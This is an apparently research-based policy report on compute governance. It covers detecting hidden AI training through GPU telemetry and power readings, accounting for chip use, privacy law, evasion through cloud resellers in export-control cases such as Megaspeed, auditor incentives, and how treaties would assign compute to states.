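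In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well software could recognise these traces. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. None of the readings contains a job's code or data. Their classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of training jobs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other jobs as training.

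Even a 3% false positive rate can make most of a cloud provider's flags wrong if few of its customers are training models. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 customers are. At those rates, the classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 20, along with about 30 of the other 980. The provider could set a stricter standard for flagging, but it would then miss more training. Either way, it should treat a flag as a reason to ask the customer a question, not as grounds for closing the account.

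Accuracy also fell to between 43% and 87% on the most difficult disguised jobs, which were of kinds the classifier had not been trained on. It stayed above 90% when Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on one model of data-centre chip and tested it on another, but classifiers trained on consumer chips often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, which is worse than guessing. A provider would therefore need training examples from hardware like its own.

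The readings are also only as trustworthy as the software that collects them. A customer renting a virtual machine normally can't alter what the provider records, but a provider could mislead a regulator by sending invented readings or replaying old ones. Current chips offer few measurements that an outsider can trust, so *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signs of activity in a chip's timing and memory behaviour.

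Measurements can also be taken from outside the machine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. The step in which training updates the model's parameters was especially easy to recognise.

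They then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways, and tested the classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%. These are strong results, but they come from one chip, and putting a probe on every server would be a large undertaking.

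A meter on the data centre's main supply would be much cheaper. In April 2026 Ansari could find no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) has since provided some, using simulated data. Its method tracks the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training, even when that rhythm drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and needed only two readings a second.

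If the regulator acted on every five-minute reading, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. Combining a day's readings works better. With a day of readings, Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 87% of runs even against the best disguise they found, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model, which would show up in the chip-hours.

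The simulated data centre was quite unlike a busy public cloud, because one job accounted for 90% of the computing load's peak power, with eight small training jobs in the background. If 200 customers share a building and none dominates, any one customer's power cycle will be much harder to find, and the meter won't show whose it is. The method also detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle will trigger it.

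### How much computing fits under a power reading?

Power readings are less useful for measuring the amount of computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple relationship:

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead

A meter measures only the left-hand side. Energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 16-bit operations alone. The same amount of electricity could therefore power about twice as many operations in one case as in another.

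This leaves room for undeclared work. If the declared work used less energy than it plausibly could have, the difference could have powered something else:

largest hidden work = (uncertainty in the energy of declared work + uncertainty in overhead) / energy per hidden operation

In the worst case, the declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity. Hidden operations could cost as little as 0.51 picojoules, and the uncertainty about overhead is worth another 0.26 of capacity:

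(2.19 − 1.10) × 0.42 / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

The meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster number format than the declared work. This upper bound may be too high, because a real schedule might never combine all the worst conditions. In an experiment, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

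The bound can be reduced to 5.9% only if the inspector re-runs the declared work on very similar hardware, knows how fast the chip's clock was running, and knows that the chip was in use throughout. The inspector must also assume that any hidden work uses as much energy as the language-model computations that were measured. Inspectors don't yet have a trustworthy way to read the clock, and without one, re-running the work barely improves on the original bound. The measurements all come from A100s, and nobody has worked out the equivalent bound for a whole data centre.

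### Accounting for every chip

In compute accounting, a data centre's operator explains what its chips did, and a verifier checks whether the unexplained time is too small to hide a violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how this could work between governments that don't trust each other, though much of it would also apply to a domestic regulator.

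The data centre would keep a register of its chips' activities. Inspectors would then re-run a sample of the declared jobs in a separate facility that both sides trusted, to see whether the results roughly matched. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors secure the machines in that facility while the owner of the code controls what information leaves. The inspectors could then confirm a result without taking a copy of the model.

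Scher and Thiergart would also limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the rest of the data centre. The slow link could carry text to and from users but not the constant exchanges between chips in a large training run. This wouldn't show where any missing chip time went, but it would make it harder to pool that time for one large job. The limit may become less useful as developers get better at training models over slow connections.

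To decide how much chip time the declared work explains, Baker and colleagues offer three methods:

| What the inspector compares | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours used, and the hours the declared work would take if done efficiently | Knowing what counts as efficient |
| Operations estimated from power use, and operations declared | Energy per operation varies, and training often repeats operations to save memory |
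| The power or traffic pattern of each job, and the pattern expected from the declared work | Someone might imitate the expected pattern |

All of them were meant for thousands of chips running for months. A cloud provider also can't hand over its customers' code for re-running without each customer's agreement, probably through a clause in the contract. If the customer is a model host, re-running its work would also mean storing samples of what its users typed.

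### Four lines in one data centre's accounts

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 H100s, the inspector wants to account for one 30-day month, and everyone reports truthfully. A model host rents 400 chips and runs them at 20% utilisation. A developer trains on 300 at 40% utilisation. A research laboratory has reserved 200 but uses them half the time, also at 40% utilisation. The last 100 are spare and switched off.

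The inspector assumes that efficient work reaches 50% utilisation. Each chip could then perform 1.28 × 10^21 FLOP in the month, and dividing the declared work by that figure gives the number of chips it explains:

| Customer | Chips | Declared FLOP | Chips explained | Chips unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model host | 400 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 160 | 240 |
| Developer | 300 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 240 | 60 |
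| Laboratory | 200 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 80 | 120 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 6.2 × 10^23 | 480 | 520 |

The unexplained chips could have performed 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than all the declared work, even though nobody has hidden anything. Over half the gap arises because the host and the developer ran their chips at low utilisation, and most of the rest comes from idle chips.

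Idle time is easier to correct for. If trusted power meters show that the spare chips were off and that the laboratory's chips stood idle for half the month, the inspector can subtract the equivalent of 200 chips. That leaves 320 unexplained, or 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The inspector must interpret the readings carefully, because an idle chip's power draw varies. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests, idle A100s drew between 63 and 96 watts, with the highest reading just after heavy work.

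The inspector might then accept that this kind of inference rarely exceeds 25% utilisation. The host's declared work would explain 320 of its 400 chips instead of 160, and the unexplained total would fall to 160 chips, or 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. This concession is reasonable if the host is honest, but if the host could have reached 50%, it would hide spare capacity equal to 160 chips. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the efficiency operators can achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach it.

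Whether the remainder is acceptable depends on the limit. At 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP a month, it would take about four years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only five months to reach the 10^24 at which the strictest treaty proposal would prohibit training. A capacity threshold avoids most of this difficulty, because the host's 400 chips have a total processing performance of 6.3 million whether they are busy or not.

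Sharing hardware makes it harder to divide the total among customers. Suppose the developer and the laboratory share 500 chips and the provider has a power reading only for the group. If the provider splits their 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP equally, it understates the developer's use by a third and reports twice the laboratory's actual use. The data centre's total would still be correct, but the provider could identify the wrong customer as exceeding a per-customer threshold. Detailed allocation logs solve this when customers take turns on whole chips. They don't help with the host's own customers, whose requests run together on the same chips, so only the host can divide that work.

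Chip-hours, electricity use and the amount of network traffic stay the same under encryption, but the provider can't see which model the host runs or how many tokens it processes, so it can't check the declared 2.1 × 10^23. An inspector who refused to accept the host's word would have to treat all 400 chips as unexplained, which would raise the remainder from 160 chips to 480. Accepting the host's word without a check would be worse, because a customer with something to hide could overstate its legitimate work.

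### Privacy and the Constitution

If the provider had to break the encryption to settle the question, it would face legal problems in the United States. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't normally restrict private companies, but courts can treat a company as the government's agent if it searches mainly to help the authorities. Lu argues that this becomes more likely when a law makes providers look at data they would otherwise leave alone.

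In Lu's view, the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would not have turned providers into government agents, because it required them to report training runs they knew about but did not require them to search for others. That reading may be too generous, since Commerce would also have asked providers about their detection tools and could have treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

Privacy protection also depends on the type of information. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people had no protected privacy in the telephone numbers they dialled, because they had given them to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of compute use similarly, which would probably leave the totals in a provisioning audit unprotected. Encrypted files are probably protected, but the Court hasn't ruled on them, and the law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption alone can't create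 a right to privacy. Providers can't easily resolve this uncertainty with a clause in their terms of service, because courts disagree about whether accepting such terms amounts to consent.

The legal status of power readings is less clear. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that police had conducted a search by using a thermal camera to measure the heat coming from a home. Privacy protection is much weaker for a data centre than for a home, and a provider that reads its own meters isn't spying on anyone's building. But a court might see a difference between a monthly electricity total and a recording detailed enough to reveal what a customer is doing.

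The First Amendment limits what the government can make companies say. The government can generally require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if this isn't too burdensome. Lu thinks that requiring a provider to report when a training run took place and how much compute it used would pass this test. Requiring the provider to give an opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not pass. Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would be compelled speech, because computer code can be a form of expression.

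A classifier's finding that a customer was probably training a model is a judgement with a known error rate, unlike a record that the customer used 500 chips for 30 days. A regulator could reduce the legal risk by requiring only the record and asking the customer what the chips were used for.

A provider can reveal less by running the classifier on its own premises and reporting only the result. Customers can also reveal less by using the secure features of some chips to prove a particular fact. Baker and colleagues describe certificates, signed by the chip, that would confirm which code and data produced a model without disclosing either. Developers have already built a limited version. The weak point is the chip's security. Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for this kind of protection, according to Intel figures that Baker and colleagues cite.

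Physical measurements can also reveal more than their users intend. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used signals leaking from hardware to recover the design and parameters of AI models, and even text that users typed. A probe that a regulator installs to recognise training could therefore be used to steal trade secrets. Slower recording should reduce that risk, and it may reduce accuracy only slightly. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256.

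## Do intermediaries weaken monitoring?

If cloud providers must report any customer that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, a customer can exceed that threshold without being reported by splitting its use among providers. One that uses 4 × 10^23 FLOP at each of three providers uses 1.2 × 10^24 in total, but each provider sees only 40% of the threshold. That is too little to trigger even Egan and Heim's first warning, at 50%. The regulator receives no report, even though all three providers have counted correctly and obeyed the law.

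AI companies spread their work across providers for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips, so the customer may not be trying to hide anything. OpenAI, for example, rents from several providers. If the law had put the duty to report on the customer, an honest customer would have reported the full 1.2 × 10^24, but if a dishonest one had reported less, the regulator would have had nothing to check the figure against.

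### What providers miss

Ansari points out that nobody yet adds up records across providers. Software for recognising training also becomes less accurate when a job runs across several providers. Because training can be spread over separate sites, a small account may be one part of a large job, which makes small users harder to rule out.

The same gap can occur within a single provider. If three subsidiaries of one group each have an account, the provider may see three customers, each at 40% of the threshold, rather than one group at 120%. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that sellers use specialised software to search company filings for hidden links between owners. They think this works well as a check before a sale but not as continuing monitoring.

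Resellers make this worse. If the customer in the example had bought its compute through a different reseller at each provider, adding up the providers' reports wouldn't help, because the customer's name wouldn't appear in any of them.

Providers also have a financial reason not to question large customers. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a customer renting 1,000 H100s pays about $22 million a year, and a provider that asks awkward questions may lose that customer to a competitor that doesn't. A small reseller has even less reason to ask, because it may get most of its income from one such customer.

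### What providers add

A regulator with enough staff for 20 inspections a year could visit each of 200 deployers once a decade. If all 200 rent from one provider, the regulator could inspect that provider every two or three weeks and find records on all of them. Avellar and Grunewald think BIS needs this kind of efficiency, because its budget and technology are too limited even for its existing checks. But one dishonest provider could falsify the records of all 200 deployers.

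The best evidence that a second set of records helps comes from tax collection. In Denmark, employers and banks report most people's income directly to the tax authority. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half. The audits found almost no evasion on income that someone else had reported, but substantial evasion on income that people reported themselves.

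Outside records can verify only the figures they cover, though. Ecuador's tax authority told some companies that other records showed more revenue than they had declared. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found in *Dodging the Taxman* that companies that corrected their revenue also raised their reported costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A cloud customer could similarly accept the provider's FLOP total but claim that most of it was inference.

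The Danish system also had an advantage that compute regulators lack. Every resident has a personal number, so the authority can easily add up what several employers report about the same person.

### Cases of rented and resold chips

In 2024, Reuters found cases of both purchases and rentals in Chinese procurement papers. In April, Taipei Times (2024) carried a Reuters report that ten Chinese bodies, including universities, had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips through resellers. The resellers filled the orders between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, just after the United States widened its export ban. Exporting those chips to China without a licence was unlawful, although some may have reached China before the ban.

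According to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, a March 2024 tender document showed that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon Web Services account with access to A100 and H100 chips. The university got the account through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. Reuters had read more than 50 tender documents and found at least 11 Chinese bodies seeking restricted American technology or cloud services. Four of them named Amazon as the provider, and all four used intermediaries. Renting chips this way did not break US rules at the time, and Amazon said that it complied with all applicable laws.

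A compute threshold would have missed Shenzhen University. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $28,000 buys about 11,000 chip-hours, or roughly 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is far below any threshold in force. An identity check with no minimum size, like the one in the Commerce Department's 2024 draft, would have applied, but Amazon would have checked Yunda's identity. The university's name would have come up only if Yunda had checked its own customers.

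A much larger rental in the same papers was even harder to trace. An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China wanted 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips and about 20 million TPP. A company in Hefei filled the order, and Reuters could not find out whose cloud it used.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for compulsory customer checks partly because only journalists discovered the Shenzhen rental. The journalists' method works only for public bodies that have to publish tenders. A private Chinese company renting a hundred times as many chips would have published no tender.

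Reuters also found Amazon advertising Anthropic's Claude models to Chinese clients and naming a Chinese games company as a user, although Anthropic's terms prohibited access from China. After Reuters asked about the posts, Amazon removed several of them without giving a reason. The games company may have complied with the terms, because Anthropic then allowed Chinese companies' subsidiaries in supported countries to use Claude. Still, a provider's sales staff could undermine a restriction that its compliance staff are supposed to enforce.

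In the next well-known case, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) describes the government's response that June. Most companies then believed such rentals were lawful. Under BIS's current reading of its October 2023 rule, they could be unlawful if one Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. According to WilmerHale, BIS wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Shenzhen University's small account at Amazon would have been lawful under either reading.

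Chinese demand for computing power in the region has continued. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* cites a November 2026 New York Times report that a Malaysian data centre with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers is due to open in 2027 and is expected to supply a Chinese technology giant. A data centre of that size would almost certainly need a licence under the November 2026 rule.

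### Megaspeed

US officials found the largest known case themselves. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024 after its own monitoring for diverted chips detected suspicious activity. In June 2025, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed on site with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive.

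The public learned of the suspicions later. Cherney of Reuters cites an October 2025 New York Times report that Megaspeed had sent Nvidia chips to Malaysia and Indonesia, where they appeared to serve customers in China remotely. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, so suppliers now need a licence to supply it, which the department will probably refuse.

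The department also listed Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in South-east Asia, according to an unnamed source cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that would be enough to rent about 190,000 H100s for a year. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that the listing is a mistake. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the government hasn't said which rules Megaspeed may have broken.

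The answer matters because the suspicions cover two activities that differ in legal status. Moving restricted chips into China without a licence was unlawful throughout. Renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia was lawful under the common reading of the rules at the time, but may have been unlawful under BIS's current reading.

The case also gives little reason to rely on checks by suppliers. Megaspeed imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centres, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore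 company*, Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship. If it did, the government was allowing sales to a company it was investigating, and otherwise Nvidia's ban failed to cover the whole group.

It was not easy to work out which companies belonged to the group. Speedmatrix belongs to Megaspeed, which belongs to another Singapore company, Swiftdata. Megaspeed had listed a second Malaysian company as a subsidiary in 2024, but by 2026 that company's only shareholder was a holding company with "Cayman" in its name, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

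The New York Times also reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data centre owned by YTL. YTL denies helping to transfer chips to Chinese customers and says it supplied only space, power, cooling and connectivity. If so, it would have had little information about who was using the chips.

Other inquiries have started by chance. Singapore opened a fraud investigation into server shipments after an anonymous tip, according to Fortune (2025), and said the case was not directly about US export controls.

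| Case | How it came to light | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Chinese bodies obtain servers, 2023–24 | Reuters, in procurement papers | Exporting the chips to China needed a US licence |
| Shenzhen University rents chips, 2024 | Reuters, in procurement papers | Allowed |
| Chinese engineers use Malaysian data centres, 2025 | Wall Street Journal | Widely thought lawful; BIS now disagrees if one Chinese company used over half the compute |
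| Megaspeed, investigated from 2024 | Commerce Department's monitoring | Moving chips to China needed a licence; rental disputed; no charges |
| Server shipments through Singapore, 2025 | Anonymous tip | Suspected fraud under Singapore law |

None of these inquiries is known to have started with a cloud provider's report. But providers had no general duty to report, and there is no public record when one turns a customer away. The cases are better evidence that voluntary checks are inadequate than that compulsory ones would fail.

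### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had a similar conflict of interest. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative. In a two-year trial, they randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid all the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

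Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters cut it most.

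Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding better people. The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because it introduced most of them together.

A cloud provider is much like an auditor under Gujarat's old system, since its income comes from customers who chose it. A regulator can't assign customers to cloud providers at random, but it can assign auditors to the providers. BIS has no system for accrediting outside auditors yet, so it could design one with assigned auditors from the start. If it let providers hire their own auditors to check their customer records or the totals in a provisioning audit, it would copy the system that failed in Gujarat.

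Paying for the auditors centrally shouldn't be difficult. An H100 rented all year at $2.50 an hour earns about $21,900. A 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise about $2.2 million a year from a provider with 100,000 chips, probably enough for several thorough audits.

Random rechecks are a cheap way to keep auditors honest, but random inspections are less useful for finding offenders. In a second Gujarat experiment, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the factories. A compute regulator should therefore keep most of its visits for providers and customers it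 has some reason to suspect.

Inspectors who sample chips at random have to draw the sample from sales records, because a sample taken from the racks can't include missing chips. If 5% of a data centre's chips are missing, an inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random from the sales records has about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The discrepancy Bloomberg reported at Megaspeed only appears when someone compares the chips in the building with the chips the company imported. Avellar and Grunewald also advise inspectors to test whether machines work, because prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers.

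### When fines are too high

Making providers liable for what they fail to report is another way to overcome their interest in keeping customers. Banks have faced such liability for decades, and it has had two unwelcome effects.

Intermediaries can weaken monitoring by reporting too much. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, modelled banks that must report suspicious transactions to the government and pay a fine if they miss a real case of money laundering. A bank can't be certain which transactions are criminal, so as the fine rises, it protects itself by also reporting transactions that look less suspicious. This makes it harder for the government to tell which reports matter. If a bank reports every transaction, its reports don't help the government identify the criminal ones at all.

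Suppose 20 of a cloud provider's 1,000 customers are breaking a limit, and the regulator has time to investigate 50. If the provider reports the 50 most suspicious customers and 15 of them are offenders, the regulator catches 15. If fear leads the provider to report 500 customers, including all 20 offenders, and the regulator investigates 50 of those at random, it catches two on average. The regulator could try to rank the 500 itself, but it knows the customers less well than the provider, which has stopped using its knowledge to narrow the list.

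Takáts found that US evidence fitted the model. As fines rose, banks filed more reports, but the number of money-laundering prosecutions fell. He suggested lower fines and a small charge for each report. Compute regulators can avoid part of the problem by setting a numerical threshold for reports, such as 10^24 FLOP, because the provider then doesn't have to judge whether the customer is suspicious. The risk is greater under rules like the 2024 draft, which would have required a report on any transaction that "could result" in the training of certain models.

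The other effect is that banks drop whole groups of customers. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures in its money-laundering controls. The following year, Barclays moved to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer companies, including some that Somali families relied on. In a survey for *Withdrawal from Correspondent Banking* (2015), the World Bank found that 75% of large international banks had cut back their accounts for foreign banks. Fines don't fully explain these cutbacks, since low profits were also a reason.

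If a cloud provider refused every reseller, or every new customer from Malaysia, some would move to providers that ask fewer questions, and the regulator would know less about them. Malaysia's investment agency has taken a more precise approach in response to the Megaspeed listing and is advising data centres not to serve seven named companies. But someone could get around that list by setting up a new company.

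### Adding up use across providers

The three-provider customer requires a different remedy, because all of its providers may be honest. The simplest is to set the reporting level below the threshold and have the regulator add up the reports. If providers reported every customer using more than 10^23 FLOP per quarter, the regulator would receive three reports of 4 × 10^23 and could see that the total was above 10^24. A customer would need more than ten providers to exceed the threshold without appearing in any report.

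A reporting threshold of 10^23 operations would produce many more reports. About 32 H100s running for a quarter at 40% utilisation reach that level and cost about $175,000, so the threshold would cover many ordinary businesses. A threshold of 3 × 10^23 would exclude most of them but still cover the customer in the example, though not a customer that split the same work among five providers.

Providers could also share records with one another, if they could get past the antitrust problem that Egan and Heim raised. Under a compromise in Singapore, six large banks have been able since April 2024 to exchange information about a customer through a platform run by the central bank, but only if the customer shows several warning signs. That condition is sensible for suspected criminals, but it wouldn't catch the three-provider customer, which looks normal to each provider. Reports to a central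 body are better for adding up compute.

The central body then has to recognise that three reports concern the same company, which is difficult if the accounts are in the names of different subsidiaries. Financial regulators faced this problem in 2008, when they struggled to work out who was exposed to the failing bank Lehman Brothers. They later introduced the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code for each company, with a public register that also records parent companies. A cloud provider could ask for this code before renting out more than a certain number of chips. The code would make honest subsidiaries easy to group. It would be less useful against a front company, which can obtain its own code, so someone would still have to check who owned the company. The ownership checks in the November 2026 rule could supply some of that information.

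US stock markets have gone further and put duties on both traders and brokers. A 2011 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day to register as a large trader. Traders count their own trades across all their brokers, because no broker can do it for them. Each registered trader receives a number and gives it to all their brokers, who attach it to their records and watch for customers who should have registered but haven't.

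The same arrangement would suit compute quite well. The customer in the example would report 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, name its three providers and give its number to each of them. The providers would each report 4 × 10^23 under that number. If the customer left one provider out and reported only 8 × 10^23, the regulator would notice the difference. The regulator would need the providers' reports to check the customer's figure, and the customer's report to learn of any chips the customer owned, because those don't appear in a cloud provider's records.

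The customer's duty should probably begin at a fairly high level of computing use, since a small deployer gains nothing from tracking its use across several clouds.

Resellers remain the most difficult part of monitoring. A provider can require them to report how much compute their large customers use, and the regulator could count any compute not assigned to an identified customer as the reseller's own. If a reseller rented 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP per quarter and identified customers for only 3 × 10^23, the other 1.2 × 10^24 would count as its own use. That would put the reseller over the threshold, and it would have to explain that use.

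## How would states answer for private data centres under an international agreement?

A regulator can make a reseller explain its compute use only if the law of the regulator's country applies to the reseller, and the companies in a compute supply chain are often in different countries. An international agreement could help, but it would add another layer of responsibility. States make the promises in a treaty, while private companies run much of the hardware and rent it to customers from other countries. Cloud providers don't sign the treaty, so they have to comply only if a state writes its promise into national law.

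More than one state may have the right to regulate a private data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two principles of international law that apply. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate what happens within its borders. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The state where the customers live may also claim jurisdiction. A government's actual control depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

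### Four ways to count the same chips

Suppose a French deployer rents 1,000 H100s located in Malaysia from a US cloud provider, which leases the chips from a Japanese finance company. In a month at 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 10^24 FLOP. If a treaty caps each country's compute, it has to specify which country's total includes this compute.

| Counting rule | State that answers | The compute goes uncounted if | What that state can easily find out |
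|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Malaysia | Malaysia hasn't joined | How many chips there are and how much power they use |
| Provider's home | United States | The United States hasn't joined | What the provider's bills show |
| Customer's home | France | France hasn't joined, or a reseller hides the customer | What the customer reports |
| Hardware owner's home | Japan | Japan hasn't joined | Who leases the chips, but little about their use |

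If every country joined and used the same rule, any of the four rules would count this compute exactly once. If only some countries joined, each rule would miss different compute. For example, counting by location would miss the French deployer's work if Malaysia stayed out, even if the other three countries joined.

Mixing the rules causes worse problems. If each of the four states uses the rule that makes it responsible, the treaty body receives four reports of the same compute, totalling 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If Malaysia counts by the provider's home and the United States counts by location, each assigns the compute to the other. France and Japan could make the same mistake, and then no state would count it.

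A treaty could avoid counting compute twice or missing it altogether by ranking the states responsible for counting it. The host state would come first, then the provider's home state, then the customer's, then the owner's. The highest-ranked state that had joined the treaty would count the compute, so it would be missed only if none of the four had joined. But if the host state hadn't joined, treaty inspectors couldn't enter the data centre, and a state such as the United States would have to rely on the provider's own records.

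Assigning data centres to the provider's home country instead of the country where they are located would move a great deal of compute from one country's total to another's. Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value. The paper also cites an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% suggests that the United States would answer for about three-quarters of the world's capacity under a rule based on the provider's home. This figure is rough because it treats investment as a measure of capacity and the data end in 2024.

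A rule based on location is probably the easiest to check, because inspectors can visit a building. It is harder to apply to inference, since a model host may send requests to different countries. Records of where each request ran would solve this, and some services already let customers choose where their requests run. Ansari considers it possible today to restrict inference to specified regions, though Anthropic's setting offers only the United States or the whole world. Counting by location also splits the total for a customer that rents in several countries, just as using several providers does.

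Most treaty proposals have based states' duties on location. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft, would have states report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends that states impose customer checks and reporting duties on cloud providers within their borders. By contrast, the US remote-access rule classifies customers by where their parent company is headquartered.

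### A draft agreement to stop large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of the most detailed proposals. The institute argues that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards such systems, possibly for decades.

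| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |

The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for technologies such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. It could also change the thresholds, but the US or China could veto a change.

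To make these limits checkable, the draft allows groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s only in declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, an unmonitored group of that size could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. The 16-H100 limit is about 47 times lower than the capacity threshold in the US remote-access rule.

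States would have 120 days to find all such groups within their jurisdiction, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any of the chips. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips would probably be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find, so the 16-chip limit would be the hardest part of the draft to enforce.

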